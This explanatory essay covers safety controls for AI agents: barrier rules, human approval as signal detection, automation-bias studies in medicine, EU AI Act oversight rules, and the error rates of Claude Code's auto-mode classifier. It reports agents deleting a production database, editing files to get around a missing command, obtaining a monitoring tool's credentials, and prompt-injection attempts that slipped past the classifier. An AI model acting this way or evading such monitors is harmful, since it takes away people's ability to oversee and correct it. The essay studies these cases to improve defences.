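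In August 2026, Anthropic opened a research preview of its Model Hardware Standard to a first group of laboratories and manufacturers, after a handful had tried it during development. The standard gives AI agents a common way to operate devices such as microscopes and robotic arms, and Fortune (2026) reports that it works with any company's language model. According to Anthropic, each device's software accepts simple commands, such as "set temperature", and produces a reference file for the agent that lists what the device can measure, what the agent can adjust, and which safety limits apply.

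A safe set is easier to define for temperatures and positions than for most things an agent does on a computer. But a limit on a setting isn't a safety controller. A vessel may keep getting hotter after its heater switches off, so a controller has to act before the temperature reaches the limit. A limit on one device also can't prevent a collision between two, because that depends on where both of them are.

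The limits are also only as reliable as the information used to set them. Users describe their equipment in ordinary language, either directly or by answering an agent's questions. A user who enters the wrong weight for a robotic arm makes the same kind of mistake as an engineer who assumes a dry road.

Any safety controller would also have to work at the machine's speed, because an agent can write a program that runs the devices directly when a task is too fast for it to reason about each step. The agent is also not a good judge of physical danger. Researchers at the biotechnology company Genentech had to help Claude recognise that errors caused by foaming samples were physical failures rather than software bugs. Anthropic says Claude's physical reasoning still needs expert oversight.

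Anthropic reports that in another of its experiments, a robot dog followed its instructions and charged towards a team of programmers until the event's organiser grabbed it and turned it off. A controller that slowed the robot as it neared a person could have stopped the charge without the organiser, as long as its sensors could recognise people reliably.

### AI agents in software

Software has no agreed measure of distance to harm. A car approaches a crash gradually, so a controller can watch the margin shrink, but a single request deleted the PocketOS database. Bloomfield and Rushby note that tolerating faults with a run-time monitor depends on well-defined safety requirements, because without them the monitor can't recognise that the system is in error.

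Some harms do have a natural measure. Suppose an agent has a budget of £10,000, and *h* is the amount left. With *k* = 0.1 per hour, the barrier rule lets the agent spend at most £1,000 an hour at first, and £500 an hour once half the money is gone. Spending the first half takes at least 6.9 hours, which gives somebody time to notice a problem. A cap on the total would let the agent spend everything in a second. However, the rule does not limit harm that the agent can cause while spending little.

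The Simplex check may be more widely useful because it doesn't need a distance. It only tests whether the system could still recover after the action. For a deletion, recovery could mean running a program that restores the data from a recent copy that the agent can't reach. A decision module could allow a deletion with a 48-hour undo period and refuse one that takes effect immediately. That rule would have stopped the PocketOS agent without anyone having to decide which data were important.

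To apply this check, the module has to predict what an action will do. This is manageable for a request to delete a volume, but much harder for a command that starts a long script. A cautious module would have to refuse such commands or try them on a copy first, which would slow the agent down.

Simplex's safety guarantee covers any complex controller, even a hostile one, but it also depends on every command passing through the decision module. This is realistic for a machine with one throttle and one set of brakes. An agent that can use the internet and write programs has many more ways to act, and it may also be able to alter the measurements that the module relies on. The agents that attacked OpenAI's systems in July 2026 obtained a monitoring tool's credentials, so the case for putting the trusted parts on separate hardware is stronger for agents than for cars.

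Some actions can't be made safe afterward. A company can cancel a leaked password, but it can't make its customers' medical records private again once outsiders have read them. To prevent a leak like that, a control has to check the agent's message before the agent sends it.

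## Human approval before an action

A person can review an agent's message or other action and approve or refuse it before it takes effect. The reviewer may spot a danger that nobody wrote a rule for, such as a patient's medical record attached to a routine invoice. To prevent harm and keep the agent useful, the reviewer has to refuse the harmful actions and approve nearly all the others.

### Approval as a detection task

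Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, treat the monitoring of AI systems as signal detection, in which people gather cues that something is wrong until they have enough evidence to step in. Each approval decision then has one of four outcomes:

| | Reviewer refuses | Reviewer approves |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful request | Harm prevented | Miss |
| Harmless request | False alarm | Work continues |

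Sensitivity is how well the reviewer can tell harmful requests from harmless ones. The threshold is how suspicious a request must look before the reviewer refuses it. A reviewer who lowers the threshold catches more harmful requests but also refuses more harmless ones. Only better sensitivity can reduce both missed harmful requests and false alarms.

To put a number on sensitivity, imagine that the reviewer gives every request a suspicion score. Harmless requests score around one average and harmful requests around a higher one. The measure *d*′ ("d-prime") is the gap between the two averages, divided by the standard deviation, which describes how widely scores vary within each group. If both groups follow bell curves of the same width, the share of harmful requests a reviewer catches depends on *d*′ and on how many harmless requests they are willing to refuse:

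| Sensitivity (*d*′) | Caught when refusing 1% of harmless requests | Caught when refusing 3% | Caught when refusing 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 3% | 10% |
| 1 | 9% | 19% | 39% |
| 2 | 37% | 55% | 76% |
| 3 | 75% | 87% | 96% |

A reviewer with a *d*′ of 0 can't tell the two groups apart and might as well refuse requests at random.

### Rare dangers among many requests

Suppose an agent makes 10,000 requests, of which 10 are dangerous, and a reviewer refuses 3% of the total. Even if the reviewer catches all 10 dangerous requests, the other 290 of the 300 refusals are wrong. A reviewer with a *d*′ of 2 would catch only five or six of the dangerous requests. If that reviewer refused 10% of harmless requests instead of 3%, they would catch about two more dangerous ones but also refuse about 700 more harmless ones.

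The cause is the low base rate of dangerous requests, which is one in a thousand here. Reviewers learn from experience to approve, because someone who approves everything is right 99.9% of the time. At 100 requests a day, a dangerous one turns up about once every ten days, and the reviewer may never learn that it was dangerous, because a leaked file can leave no trace. A needless refusal stops the work immediately, and somebody has to sort out why. A conscientious reviewer can therefore drift towards approving everything, even without the loss of vigilance that comes from long, uneventful monitoring.

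Asking people for approval less often can help, provided that the requests removed are harmless. In Anthropic's internal use, a sandbox cut Claude Code's permission prompts by 84%. The same cut would reduce 10,000 requests to 1,600. If ten of the original requests were dangerous and all ten remained, the share of dangerous requests would rise from one in 1,000 to one in 160. But if the sandbox allowed some of the dangerous actions without a prompt, nobody would review them.

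How often reviewers see a problem may also affect how readily they flag one. *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* raises this possibility for hospitals that use AI to sort scans by risk. Radiologists who read a list with an unusually high share of cancers may become more or less willing to report one, without noticing the change. If people reviewing an agent's requests became more willing to refuse them, that would probably be welcome.

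### What approval rates show

Anthropic reported in May 2026 that Claude Code users approved roughly 93% of permission prompts, and said approval fatigue had appeared within weeks of launch. By August the approval rate was 97%. Anthropic says most prompts are probably for safe, routine commands, but thinks a rate this high suggests that many users approve by reflex.

The approval rate alone can't show how well users catch dangerous requests. If one request in a thousand were dangerous, a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9% of requests, more than Claude Code's users do. Users who approve 97% could be catching every dangerous request or none. The rise from 93% to 97% also doesn't prove that users became less careful, because the agent's requests may have improved or the mix of prompts may have changed.

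Users do refuse other things, including 39% of the plans that Claude presents for approval. They therefore do not simply agree to whatever appears on the screen. The rejection rate is weaker evidence that they overlook dangerous commands, because people can reject a plan for many reasons unrelated to danger, such as preferring a different design. Unsatisfactory plans are also likely to be much more common than dangerous commands, and a plan in plain English is easier to judge than a line of code.

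The approval rate also leaves out the prompts that users have chosen not to see. According to Anthropic, 62% of users have at some point switched off permission checks or chosen "don't ask again" for shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions start with the checks off. Experienced users let actions through automatically about twice as often as new users, but they also interrupt the agent more often. Some of them seem to have switched from approving each action to supervising the agent as it works.

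To find out how many dangerous requests people miss, researchers have to plant some and count the approvals. Anthropic did this in an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, who approved most of the dangerous commands they saw.

### What the reviewer needs

Approval prevents a harm if the reviewer sees the facts that matter, understands them, has time to consider them, has a reason to refuse, and is free to do so.

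Approval requests often leave out the fact a person most needs to judge the action. With the method for stealing files from Claude Cowork, for example, a request to approve the upload would have looked legitimate unless it showed whose account would receive the files. A request to run a script may give the script's name but not what the script does.

The problem is worse if the agent describes the action. The agent that reportedly deleted 48,000 original files may have misidentified them as part of the copy. If it had asked for approval to delete files from the copy, the developer would have had every reason to agree. A prompt is more useful if a separate program works out the consequences, for example by following the folder link and listing the files that would be deleted.

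Whether reviewers understand the action they are asked to approve depends on who they are. Anthropic considers approval workable for Claude Code because its typical user is a developer who can read commands. It doesn't expect the office workers who use Claude Cowork to be able to do this. One of its examples is a one-line command that finds and deletes every file whose name ends in ".tmp". More time to read that line wouldn't help an office worker judge it. Anthropic recommends a fixed boundary for these users, with no exceptions for them to approve.

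Even experts can lack the time to check everything an AI does. In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) gave psychologists and computer scientists 20 minutes to oversee an AI's grading of 82 student test answers, less than 15 seconds per answer. Participants often tried to check every answer, but found this ineffective and frustrating. They preferred to work out where the AI was weak and check there, or to concentrate on borderline cases. These were the participants' own impressions, and people who check selectively will miss errors where they trust the AI. But nobody can read 82 answers properly in 20 minutes, and a developer who gets hundreds of approval prompts a day has a similar problem.

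An approver's incentives affect how likely harm must be before they refuse an action. Suppose a needless refusal wastes one minute of the company's time and a deleted database wastes 10,000. The company gains from a refusal whenever the chance of deletion is above about one in 10,000. An employee who would bear the whole delay but only a hundredth of the loss gains only when the chance is above about one in 100. Even an honest employee may therefore approve requests that the company would want to refuse. Gaube and colleagues warn that productivity targets can have this effect by rewarding people for accepting an AI's output quickly.

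Finally, a reviewer is free to refuse only if they have the authority to do so and a tolerable alternative to approving the action. If refusing would leave a database migration half finished, or a manager has already promised the result to a customer, the reviewer may approve an action they distrust.

### Automation bias in medicine

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion even when other evidence shows it is wrong. It lowers a reviewer's sensitivity because the reviewer treats the suggestion itself as evidence that nothing is wrong. Much of the controlled evidence comes from medicine, where researchers can plant wrong advice in cases with a known answer.

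According to the review *Augmentation or erosion?*, the clearest estimate comes from an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues (2023). They asked 27 radiologists to read 50 mammograms and assign each to a standard category of cancer risk. Each mammogram came with a suggested category, which the radiologists believed came from a new AI product. The suggestions were right in all of the first ten cases, which established the system's credibility, and wrong in 12 of the other 40.

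A smaller study, *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, tested the effect of false alarms. Nine readers looked for aneurysms, bulges in blood vessels, in 20 brain scans, once with AI markings and once without. In some scans the AI had marked an aneurysm that wasn't there. In both experiments, less experienced readers followed the AI's errors more:

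| Readers' experience | Mammograms rated correctly: right suggestion | Mammograms rated correctly: wrong suggestion | Falsely marked brain scans rated normal: without AI | Falsely marked brain scans rated normal: with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 79.7% | 19.8% | 63.3% | 23.3% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% | 60.0% | 46.7% |
| High | 82.3% | 45.5% | 63.3% | 63.3% |

The mammogram figures compare readings made with wrong suggestions to readings made with right ones, so part of each gap may exist because the right suggestions helped. Even so, very experienced radiologists rated fewer than half of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was wrong. The same level of experience fully protected readers in the aneurysm study, but that result is based on only 30 readings per group.

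More recent trials used advice from real chatbots. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial run in Pakistan between June and August 2025. The 44 physicians had all completed 20 hours of training on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half the physicians, the researchers had inserted errors into three of the six recommendations.

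Physicians who received only correct recommendations scored 84.9% on diagnostic reasoning, while those who received the flawed set scored 73.3%. The adjusted difference was 14 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). Half of the flawed set was correct, so if the whole effect came from the three bad cases, the loss on those cases may have been around 28 points. The effect on physicians who read the bad advice could be larger still, because only about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician.

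Every participant in the trial had access to AI, so it doesn't show that the physicians would have done better without it. The review *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* describes a simulated study of 223 health professionals that did include a baseline. Correct AI support made accurate decisions much more likely, and incorrect support lowered accuracy below the baseline. The review also reports that people defer more when an answer is harder to check, and that explanations from the AI don't reliably help and sometimes increase trust in a wrong answer.

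Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* describes a study in which physicians stayed accurate when an AI gave bad advice with a convincing rationale, while medical students on the same task deferred to the AI more. Experience seems to help in most of these studies, but by very different amounts, perhaps because experts could check the advice more easily in some tasks than in others.

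Researchers have also tried to reduce the bias. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) gave 72 AI-trained physicians six cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. Three of the recommendations contained deliberate errors. Half of the physicians also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark, along with an accuracy rating and a coloured traffic light for each recommendation. They scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the other half (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

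This is a useful gain, but the traffic light both reminded physicians to be careful and gave them a second opinion on which advice to doubt, based on ratings from three other language models. The cue will fail when all the models make the same mistake, which may happen more often with natural errors than with errors that researchers insert into one model's answer.

It is unclear how well these results apply to agents. In the mammogram experiment's later cases and in the two chatbot trials, 30% to 50% of the advice was wrong, so participants had far more chances to become suspicious than a developer is likely to get. People who approve an agent's commands may therefore do worse. But some dangerous commands are easier to judge than a diagnosis. Any qualified person who reads them will see the danger, so the main risk is that nobody reads them.

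### Approval as cover for a flawed system

The policy scholar Ben Green argued in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) that if people often can't catch a machine's errors, requiring them to do so may make things worse. An agency that wants to use an unreliable algorithm can answer its critics by pointing to the official who makes the final decision. If that official can't correct the algorithm, the policy has legitimised a flawed system without making it safer. Before an agency relies on human oversight, Green would require it to justify using an algorithm at all and to produce evidence that people can do the oversight it proposes.

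The reviewer may also take the blame. In 2019 the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish used the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who is blamed for an automated system's failure despite having had little control over it. Taking the blame protects the system and its makers, much as a car's crumple zone protects the people inside by absorbing the force of a crash. Suppose the PocketOS agent had asked a developer to approve its delete request, and the prompt had shown only a volume's identification number. If the developer had said yes, the records would have shown a human decision. The investigation might then have focused more on the developer's mistake than on the powerful token or the backups that disappeared with the data.

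Gaube and colleagues accept both warnings but argue that organisations can design oversight that works. Their framework came out of a summer 2025 seminar of researchers in computing, psychology, law and philosophy at Schloss Dagstuhl, a German centre for computer science. They define effective oversight as oversight that makes harm less likely or less severe.

The framework sets three conditions for monitoring and two for intervention:

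- the relevant information reaches the reviewer in time;
- the reviewer notices it;
- the reviewer interprets it correctly;
- the reviewer has the authority, skill and willingness to act;
- a suitable intervention exists and is practical, given how often people would need it and the effort and risk involved.

Checking each condition separately helps an organisation find out why approval fails. A better display may help if reviewers miss a detail at the end of a long command, but training is more likely to help if they notice the detail and misjudge it.

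Gaube and colleagues also treat the person who reviews individual outputs as one of several people overseeing the system. Developers look for patterns across many cases and can redesign the system, while compliance staff enforce legal and contractual duties. This division of work helps reviewers catch rare dangers, because a developer who sees that they have approved the same harmless request 5,000 times can write a rule for it, which leaves them fewer prompts to review.

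The researchers turned the framework into a template and tried it on hiring, air traffic control, automated insulin delivery and medical diagnosis. In the hiring case, they found that two people shared responsibility for oversight, so each might leave a problem to the other. These exercises show that the template can expose a weak design, but not that organisations that use it suffer less harm. Gaube and colleagues also concede that real-time oversight may not be feasible for systems made up of many interacting models or agents.

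Green and the Dagstuhl group both want evidence that oversight works, so they disagree less than they first appear to. An organisation could get some of this evidence by mixing fake dangerous requests with the real ones and recording how many of the fakes its reviewers refuse. Adding 90 fakes to the earlier example would raise the share of requests that look dangerous from one in 1,000 to about one in 100, and would give reviewers feedback that real requests seldom provide. Reviewers might learn to recognise the fakes instead of the danger, so the fakes would have to be realistic and varied.

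### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

The European Union has made human oversight a legal requirement for AI systems that it classes as high-risk, such as those that screen job applicants. The current text, on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, requires developers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people in charge of oversight must be able to:

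- understand what the system can and can't do, and monitor it for unexpected behaviour;
- remain aware of automation bias;
- interpret its output correctly;
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- intervene, or stop the system so that it halts in a safe state.

Article 14 of the EU AI Act doesn't generally require a person to approve each action. But when a system is used for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces at a distance, nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. EU or national lawmakers can waive this requirement for policing, migration, border control and asylum if they consider it disproportionate.

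If each of two reviewers wrongly confirmed 30% of false matches, and their errors were independent, both would confirm only 9%. But they may look at the same blurred photograph and the same confident suggestion from the system, so they will tend to make the same errors. They may also rely on each other, as in the hiring example, which is presumably why the law requires separate checks.

Article 14 covers information, understanding and the power to refuse, but doesn't mention the reviewer's time or incentives. On automation bias, it only requires developers to make it possible for reviewers to be aware of the tendency. Laux and Ruschemeier argue in *Automation bias in the AI Act* (2025) that this doesn't adequately address the system's design and the context of its use, which also cause the bias. The Pakistani trial supports their concern, since physicians still followed bad advice after 20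 hours of training on AI, so awareness was not enough. The training may have helped somewhat, but the trial couldn't measure this because it had no untrained group.

These requirements do not apply yet. Article 14 was due to take effect for the first group of high-risk systems in August 2026, but the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed it. It will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems that count as high-risk because of how they are used, such as in hiring, and from 2 August 2028 to those that are part of regulated products. Systems on the market before these dates will generally have to comply only if their design later changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless.

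## Automated reviewers compared with human approvers

In March 2026, Anthropic added auto mode to Claude Code. In this mode an automated reviewer, which is a trained model, approves or blocks actions in the user's place. Auto mode became the default on most individual and team plans in August. According to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*, the newest versions start interactive sessions in auto mode unless someone has changed the settings.

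### How auto mode decides

Claude Code applies its programmed rules first. A "deny" rule blocks an action and an "ask" rule sends it to the user, and the reviewing model, which Anthropic calls the classifier, cannot override either. Claude Code then allows most actions that only read files and most edits inside the working folder, which users can check and reverse later. Nearly everything else, including most shell commands, goes to the classifier.

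The classifier reads the user's messages, the project's standing instructions, and the commands that the agent has run or is trying to run. Claude Code withholds the agent's explanations and the output of its commands. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives two reasons. The agent could otherwise mislead the classifier, for instance by asserting that the user had already agreed. An attacker's instructions also tend to arrive in command output, and they can't directly influence a classifier that never reads it. In Anthropic's tests, the classifier did worse when it had this material.

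The classifier's rules are written in ordinary English. By default it blocks production deployments, mass deletion in cloud storage, and force-pushes, which can overwrite a shared code history. Users can lift many of these blocks by asking for the exact action. "Force-push this branch" counts as permission, but "clean up the repo" doesn't. The classifier is supposed to block some actions even if the user asks for them, such as sending code or secrets to an outsider.

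Each review has up to two stages. A fast check answers yes or no and leans towards blocking. If it objects, the model reasons through the case before deciding. In March, Anthropic reported these error rates:

| | Harmless actions blocked (10,000 real actions) | Overreaching actions missed (52 real actions) | Data leaks missed (1,000 invented attempts) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast check alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
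| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The second stage removes nearly all the false alarms but lets through about three times as many dangerous actions. The 17% figure comes from about nine misses, so the true rate for such actions could plausibly be between 9% and 30%.

When auto mode blocks an action, Claude looks for another way to do the task or asks the user. After repeated blocks, auto mode returns the decision to the user. It originally ended unattended runs at that point. Anthropic now lets those runs continue without the blocked action, so the agent can keep trying alternatives.

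### Differences from a rule and from a person

A programmed constraint matches predefined patterns, while a classifier interprets what a command would do. An "ask" rule for commands that begin with "git push", for example, misses the same command with an option inserted after "git". A classifier can recognise both versions, but it can also misjudge either one. Anthropic therefore tells organisations to write a deny rule for actions that must never run.

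Limits that users state in conversation are less secure than written rules. If a user says "don't push", the classifier treats this as a reason to block pushes. But it finds the limit by rereading the conversation at each check, and Claude Code shortens long conversations to save space. The limit is lost if this shortening removes the user's message.

Fatigue and deadline pressure can affect a human approver but not a classifier. However, a classifier can use only the context it is given, while a person might remember that the auditors still need a folder, or call someone to check.

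### The experiment with 1,053 testers

In August, Anthropic published a direct comparison between auto mode and people. A research vendor recruited 1,053 professional testers for a coding study in a specially built test environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not on what. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one permission prompt, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Nothing dangerous ran if they did.

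Testers refused 143 of the dangerous commands (13.6%), while auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). Auto mode blocked 800 commands that testers had approved, and testers refused only 6 that auto mode allowed. Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while auto mode's block rate stayed flat.

These results count only dangerous commands. A fair comparison also requires the false alarm rates, which Anthropic didn't report for this experiment. Its other figures allow a rough estimate of sensitivity (*d*′). In the March tests, the classifier caught 83% of overreaching actions and blocked 0.4% of harmless ones, for a *d*′ of about 3.6. If the testers refused harmless prompts as often as Claude Code's users refuse prompts in general, about 3% of the time, their *d*′ was about 0.8. The estimate mixes different people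 and commands, but the gap is too large for a stricter threshold alone to explain.

The test setting probably made people look worse than they would at work. The testers had no files of their own to lose, and they may have assumed, correctly, that nothing in a test environment could do real damage. The danger was also obvious from the text of the command, which favors a classifier that reads little else. Anthropic commissioned the study to evaluate its own product, although an outside vendor collected the data.

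Fatigue may explain only part of the decline over a session. Anthropic's article doesn't say whether the vendor chose the moment for the dangerous prompt at random, so the testers who reached 50 prompts may have been the ones who clicked through fastest.

The programmer Simon Willison accepted that auto mode is better than asking people to approve every few steps, but noted that it still missed 11% of the dangerous commands. He also asked for more independent confirmation of Anthropic's safety results, especially on malicious instructions hidden in material the agent reads.

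### Specialists and rare decisions

The experiment tested people approving a stream of routine prompts. By contrast, a database administrator whom the agent consults once a month about a production deletion knows the system, has time to check, and will have to deal with the consequences. Anthropic conceded in March that auto mode is arguably a step backwards for people who already review every action carefully.

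Nobody knows how many dangerous commands such a specialist would catch. Showing fewer prompts would probably not help enough, since testers approved about 83% of the dangerous commands even early in a session. Any improvement over the testers would have to come mostly from the specialist's knowledge of the system and personal stake in the outcome.

Experts are also less independent of an agent than one might expect. *Who's Aligned to Whom?* (Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin, October 2026) reports a randomised trial with 50 specialists in causal inference, the study of cause and effect in data. Each specialist analysed a dataset with an AI agent and recommended a policy. For each of four analytical decisions, a coin flip determined which of two defensible options the agent would favour, and the agent then made the best honest case for that option. The specialists chose the agent's option 86%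 of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. When later asked to justify their choices, 77% repeated the agent's arguments, but only 15% mentioned the agent.

Both options in this trial were reasonable, so following the agent wasn't a mistake. A specialist may be much harder to persuade that deleting the only backup is a good idea. Still, the result suggests showing specialists the proposed action and its likely effects before they read the agent's argument for it. Auto mode already removes the agent's explanations to protect its classifier from being persuaded by them.

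### Harm in real sessions

From May to June 2026, Anthropic also examined real-world sessions that its safety systems had flagged, using only accounts that had agreed to share their data. A model graded each session for the severity of any harm and for how explicitly the user had asked for the harmful action. Severe harm meant damage on the scale of deleting rows from a production database. Among flagged sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained severe harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% in auto mode. The rate was higher with manual approval at every level of severity.

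These are shares of flagged sessions, so they depend on how many harmless sessions the safety systems also flagged. Suppose each mode produced 24 severely harmful sessions per million, and the systems flagged all of them. If the systems flagged 1,000 sessions per million in auto mode and 381 with manual approval, the shares would be 2.4% and 6.3%, even though the two modes were equally dangerous. This could happen if, for example, the systems also flagged sessions in which the classifier had blocked a dangerous command.

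Users also choose their mode, and Anthropic recommends manual approval for sensitive work, where mistakes are more likely to be severe. The comparison is therefore weaker evidence than the experiment. It still makes it less likely that auto mode caused far more harm than manual approval in ordinary use, a problem that a laboratory test could have missed.

### Tests by outside organisations

Anthropic hired two outside organisations to attack auto mode. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, inserted invented attacks into records of real coding sessions. Anthropic strengthened the classifier against the attacks that had worked, mainly by giving it more information about the environment it was protecting. Apollo then tested the classifier on a separate set of attacks that Anthropic had no access to. The new version caught about half of the attacks in this set that the old one had missed,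 and missed about 2% of those the old one had caught. This suggests that the improvements weren't limited to the attacks Anthropic had studied. Over both sets, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%.

Trajectory Labs tested prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that the agent reads. It ran 72 scenarios ten times each, and none of the 720 attempts succeeded against any of three Claude models in auto mode. But even with auto mode off and no other safeguards, only 0.09% of attacks succeeded on average, so the result is due mostly to the models' own resistance rather than the classifier.

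The results for OpenAI's Codex are more informative about the value of a reviewer. Attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded in 19.03% of attempts when the model had full access and in 5.83% when Codex's automated reviewer was on. The setup that included the reviewer cut successful attacks by about two-thirds, on a model that was easier to hijack.

Other attacks on auto mode did succeed. Later in August, a researcher named Rehberger got past it in three or four of five runs with each of several methods, according to Crosley's *Claude Code Auto Mode Is Not a Security Boundary*.

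### Harm the classifier cannot see

A classifier can prevent a harm only if the context it receives reveals the harm. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 102 pairs of tasks. The tasks in each pair had the same request and command, but in one of them the program that the command started also deleted or overwrote a file it should have left alone. With auto mode on, 62.7% of the dangerous tasks ended in harm. The study used a Chinese model as the agent and an OpenAI model as the classifier, so the result is better evidence about auto mode's design than about the classifier Anthropic runs.

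In a similar example, a user asks the agent to update a database with the command "make migrate", and the program behind that command also drops three tables. The command matches the request exactly, and nothing that auto mode's classifier reads would indicate a problem.

Making the reviewer stricter doesn't solve this problem. When Wu and colleagues gave their own reviewer the full conversation but no information about a command's effects, 17.6% of the dangerous tasks still ended in harm, and the reviewer blocked 61.8% of the harmless twins. Their solution, Caper, saves a snapshot of the agent's container and runs the command there with the network off. The reviewer gets a summary of what changed, and Caper then keeps the result or restores the snapshot. With Caper, 7.8% of the dangerous tasks ended in harm, and the reviewer blocked 1.0% of the harmless twins. In the database example, the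 summary showed that the file had shrunk from 32 to 20 kilobytes. The reviewer blocked the command, and the agent then made a backup and ran only the part it needed.

Caper works best when the damage is local. At PocketOS, the agent deleted the database by sending a request to the hosting provider, Railway. A trial run with the network off would have recorded the attempt to contact Railway, but couldn't have shown what the volume contained. A program may also behave differently on its next run, and Wu and colleagues didn't test attackers who try to exploit this.

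Some actions never reach auto mode's classifier. In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Code 128 deliberately ambiguous requests, such as "my stale job for ticket 4812 could use attention". The agent attempted 142 unsafe actions, and auto mode let 115 of them (81%) through. The classifier never saw 51 of those 115 because they were edits to files in the working folder. For instance, when the agent couldn't find the usual command for cancelling a job, it edited the file that listed the jobs. This route may be less common in practice, since a real computing cluster seldom keeps its list of jobs in a project folder.

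The classifier also did badly on the actions it reviewed. It blocked 30% of the unsafe ones and 32% of the safe ones, so its *d*′ on these requests was about zero. Ji and colleagues placed permitted and forbidden targets very close together, and they warn against comparing their result with Anthropic's 17%. The test also dates from April, and Anthropic has changed the classifier since. But ambiguous requests are common, and a second opinion would be most useful for them.

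Anthropic has responded to such gaps by giving the classifier more information and by blocking some actions whose effects are unclear. Claude Code now checks for unsaved work before running a command that could discard it, and passes the result to the classifier. If a command would delete a whole folder but identifies it by a name explained only in earlier output, the classifier blocks the command until the agent writes out the path.

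### Requests that do not deserve trust

Auto mode checks actions against the user's request, so it relies on that request being trustworthy. That assumption failed when an Anthropic researcher tricked a colleague into pasting in a prompt that leaked credentials. Anthropic noted that when the user types the instruction, there is nothing anomalous for a classifier to detect. The ban on sending secrets to outsiders now applies no matter who asks, but it works only if the classifier recognises the leak.

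An honest request can mislead the classifier too. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined in March, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly treated the user as having agreed to it. In one example, it took a request to "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) as permission for a force-push. Anthropic tried rewriting the classifier's instructions but found no version whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

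The problem gets worse when one agent gives work to another. The first agent's instructions look like a user's to the classifier reviewing the second agent, so everything in them appears authorised. Auto mode therefore reviews the task when the first agent hands it over, while the user's original request is still available for comparison.

### Errors shared with the agent

A reviewer adds little protection if it makes the same mistakes as the agent. Auto mode's classifier is a Claude model, normally Sonnet 5, and in some configurations it is the same model as the agent. Hiding the agent's reasoning stops the classifier from adopting a mistaken argument, but two similar models can still misread a vague request in the same way.

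Claude had really attempted the 52 overreaching actions in Anthropic's data, so the 17% miss rate includes any errors that the agent and the classifier share. The miss rate was lower for dangers that didn't come from the agent's own judgement, at 5.7% for the invented leaks and 11% for the commands planted in the testers' prompts. Shared errors could explain the difference, but so could real cases being harder, and 52 actions are too few to tell which.

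### High-stakes changes

Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves. Users can add "ask" rules for high-stakes commands and stay in auto mode for everything else. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* describes a developer who uses auto mode for all his own coding but goes back to approving actions himself when Claude reviews a colleague's code for him.

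This advice makes sense if the prompts are few and go to someone who knows the system. A team that sends every production command to whichever developer is free would recreate the conditions of the company's own experiment, in which testers approved 86% of the dangerous commands.

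## Human monitoring and taking over

An agent that needs a person's approval to act waits if that person steps away, but an agent that is only being monitored carries on unsupervised. Monitoring interrupts the work much less, which appeals to people who are tired of permission prompts. It prevents harm only if the person can understand what the system is doing in time to intervene.

### The time budget

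The time budget is the time between the first sign of trouble and the last moment at which anyone can still prevent the harm. Monitoring works if

time to notice + time to understand + time to act < time budget.

If a car travelling at 20 metres per second on a dry road needs 33.3 metres to stop once the brakes are on, and an obstacle comes into view 100 metres ahead, the driver has 66.7 metres, or 3.3 seconds, in which to start braking. A driver who sees the obstacle at once and needs 1.5 seconds to start braking can stop in time. If the same driver looks up three seconds later, only 0.3 seconds remain, and the car will hit the obstacle.

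In trading, losses grow while people work out what is happening. On 1 August 2012 the American firm Knight Capital installed new software on seven of its eight order-routing servers and missed the eighth, where the change reactivated an old, faulty function. In about 45 minutes, Knight's mistaken trades lost it more than $460 million, or roughly $10 million a minute. If the firm could have absorbed a loss of $50 million, its staff had about five minutes from the opening of the market to stop the trading.

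Knight's staff could have started looking for the problem before trading began. According to the Securities and Exchange Commission's 2013 order, Knight's systems had already sent them 97 emails mentioning an error, but Knight hadn't designed these messages as alerts and nobody acted on them. When staff did notice the problem, they misunderstood it and removed the new software from the seven servers where it worked, and those servers began to malfunction too.

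With a software agent, a person can have almost no time to intervene. At PocketOS, interrupting the agent would not have recalled the delete request once the hosting provider had received it. To prevent the deletion, a developer would have had to react to an earlier sign, such as the agent opening a file unrelated to its task, and realise that the access token in that file could delete production data.

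Having plenty of time to intervene doesn't guarantee success either. OpenAI's staff had two weeks between the alert of 27 June and the break-in at Hugging Face, but they misjudged how serious the alert was. The instructor who watched a student's F-16 dive over Arizona understood the danger but could intervene only by radio.

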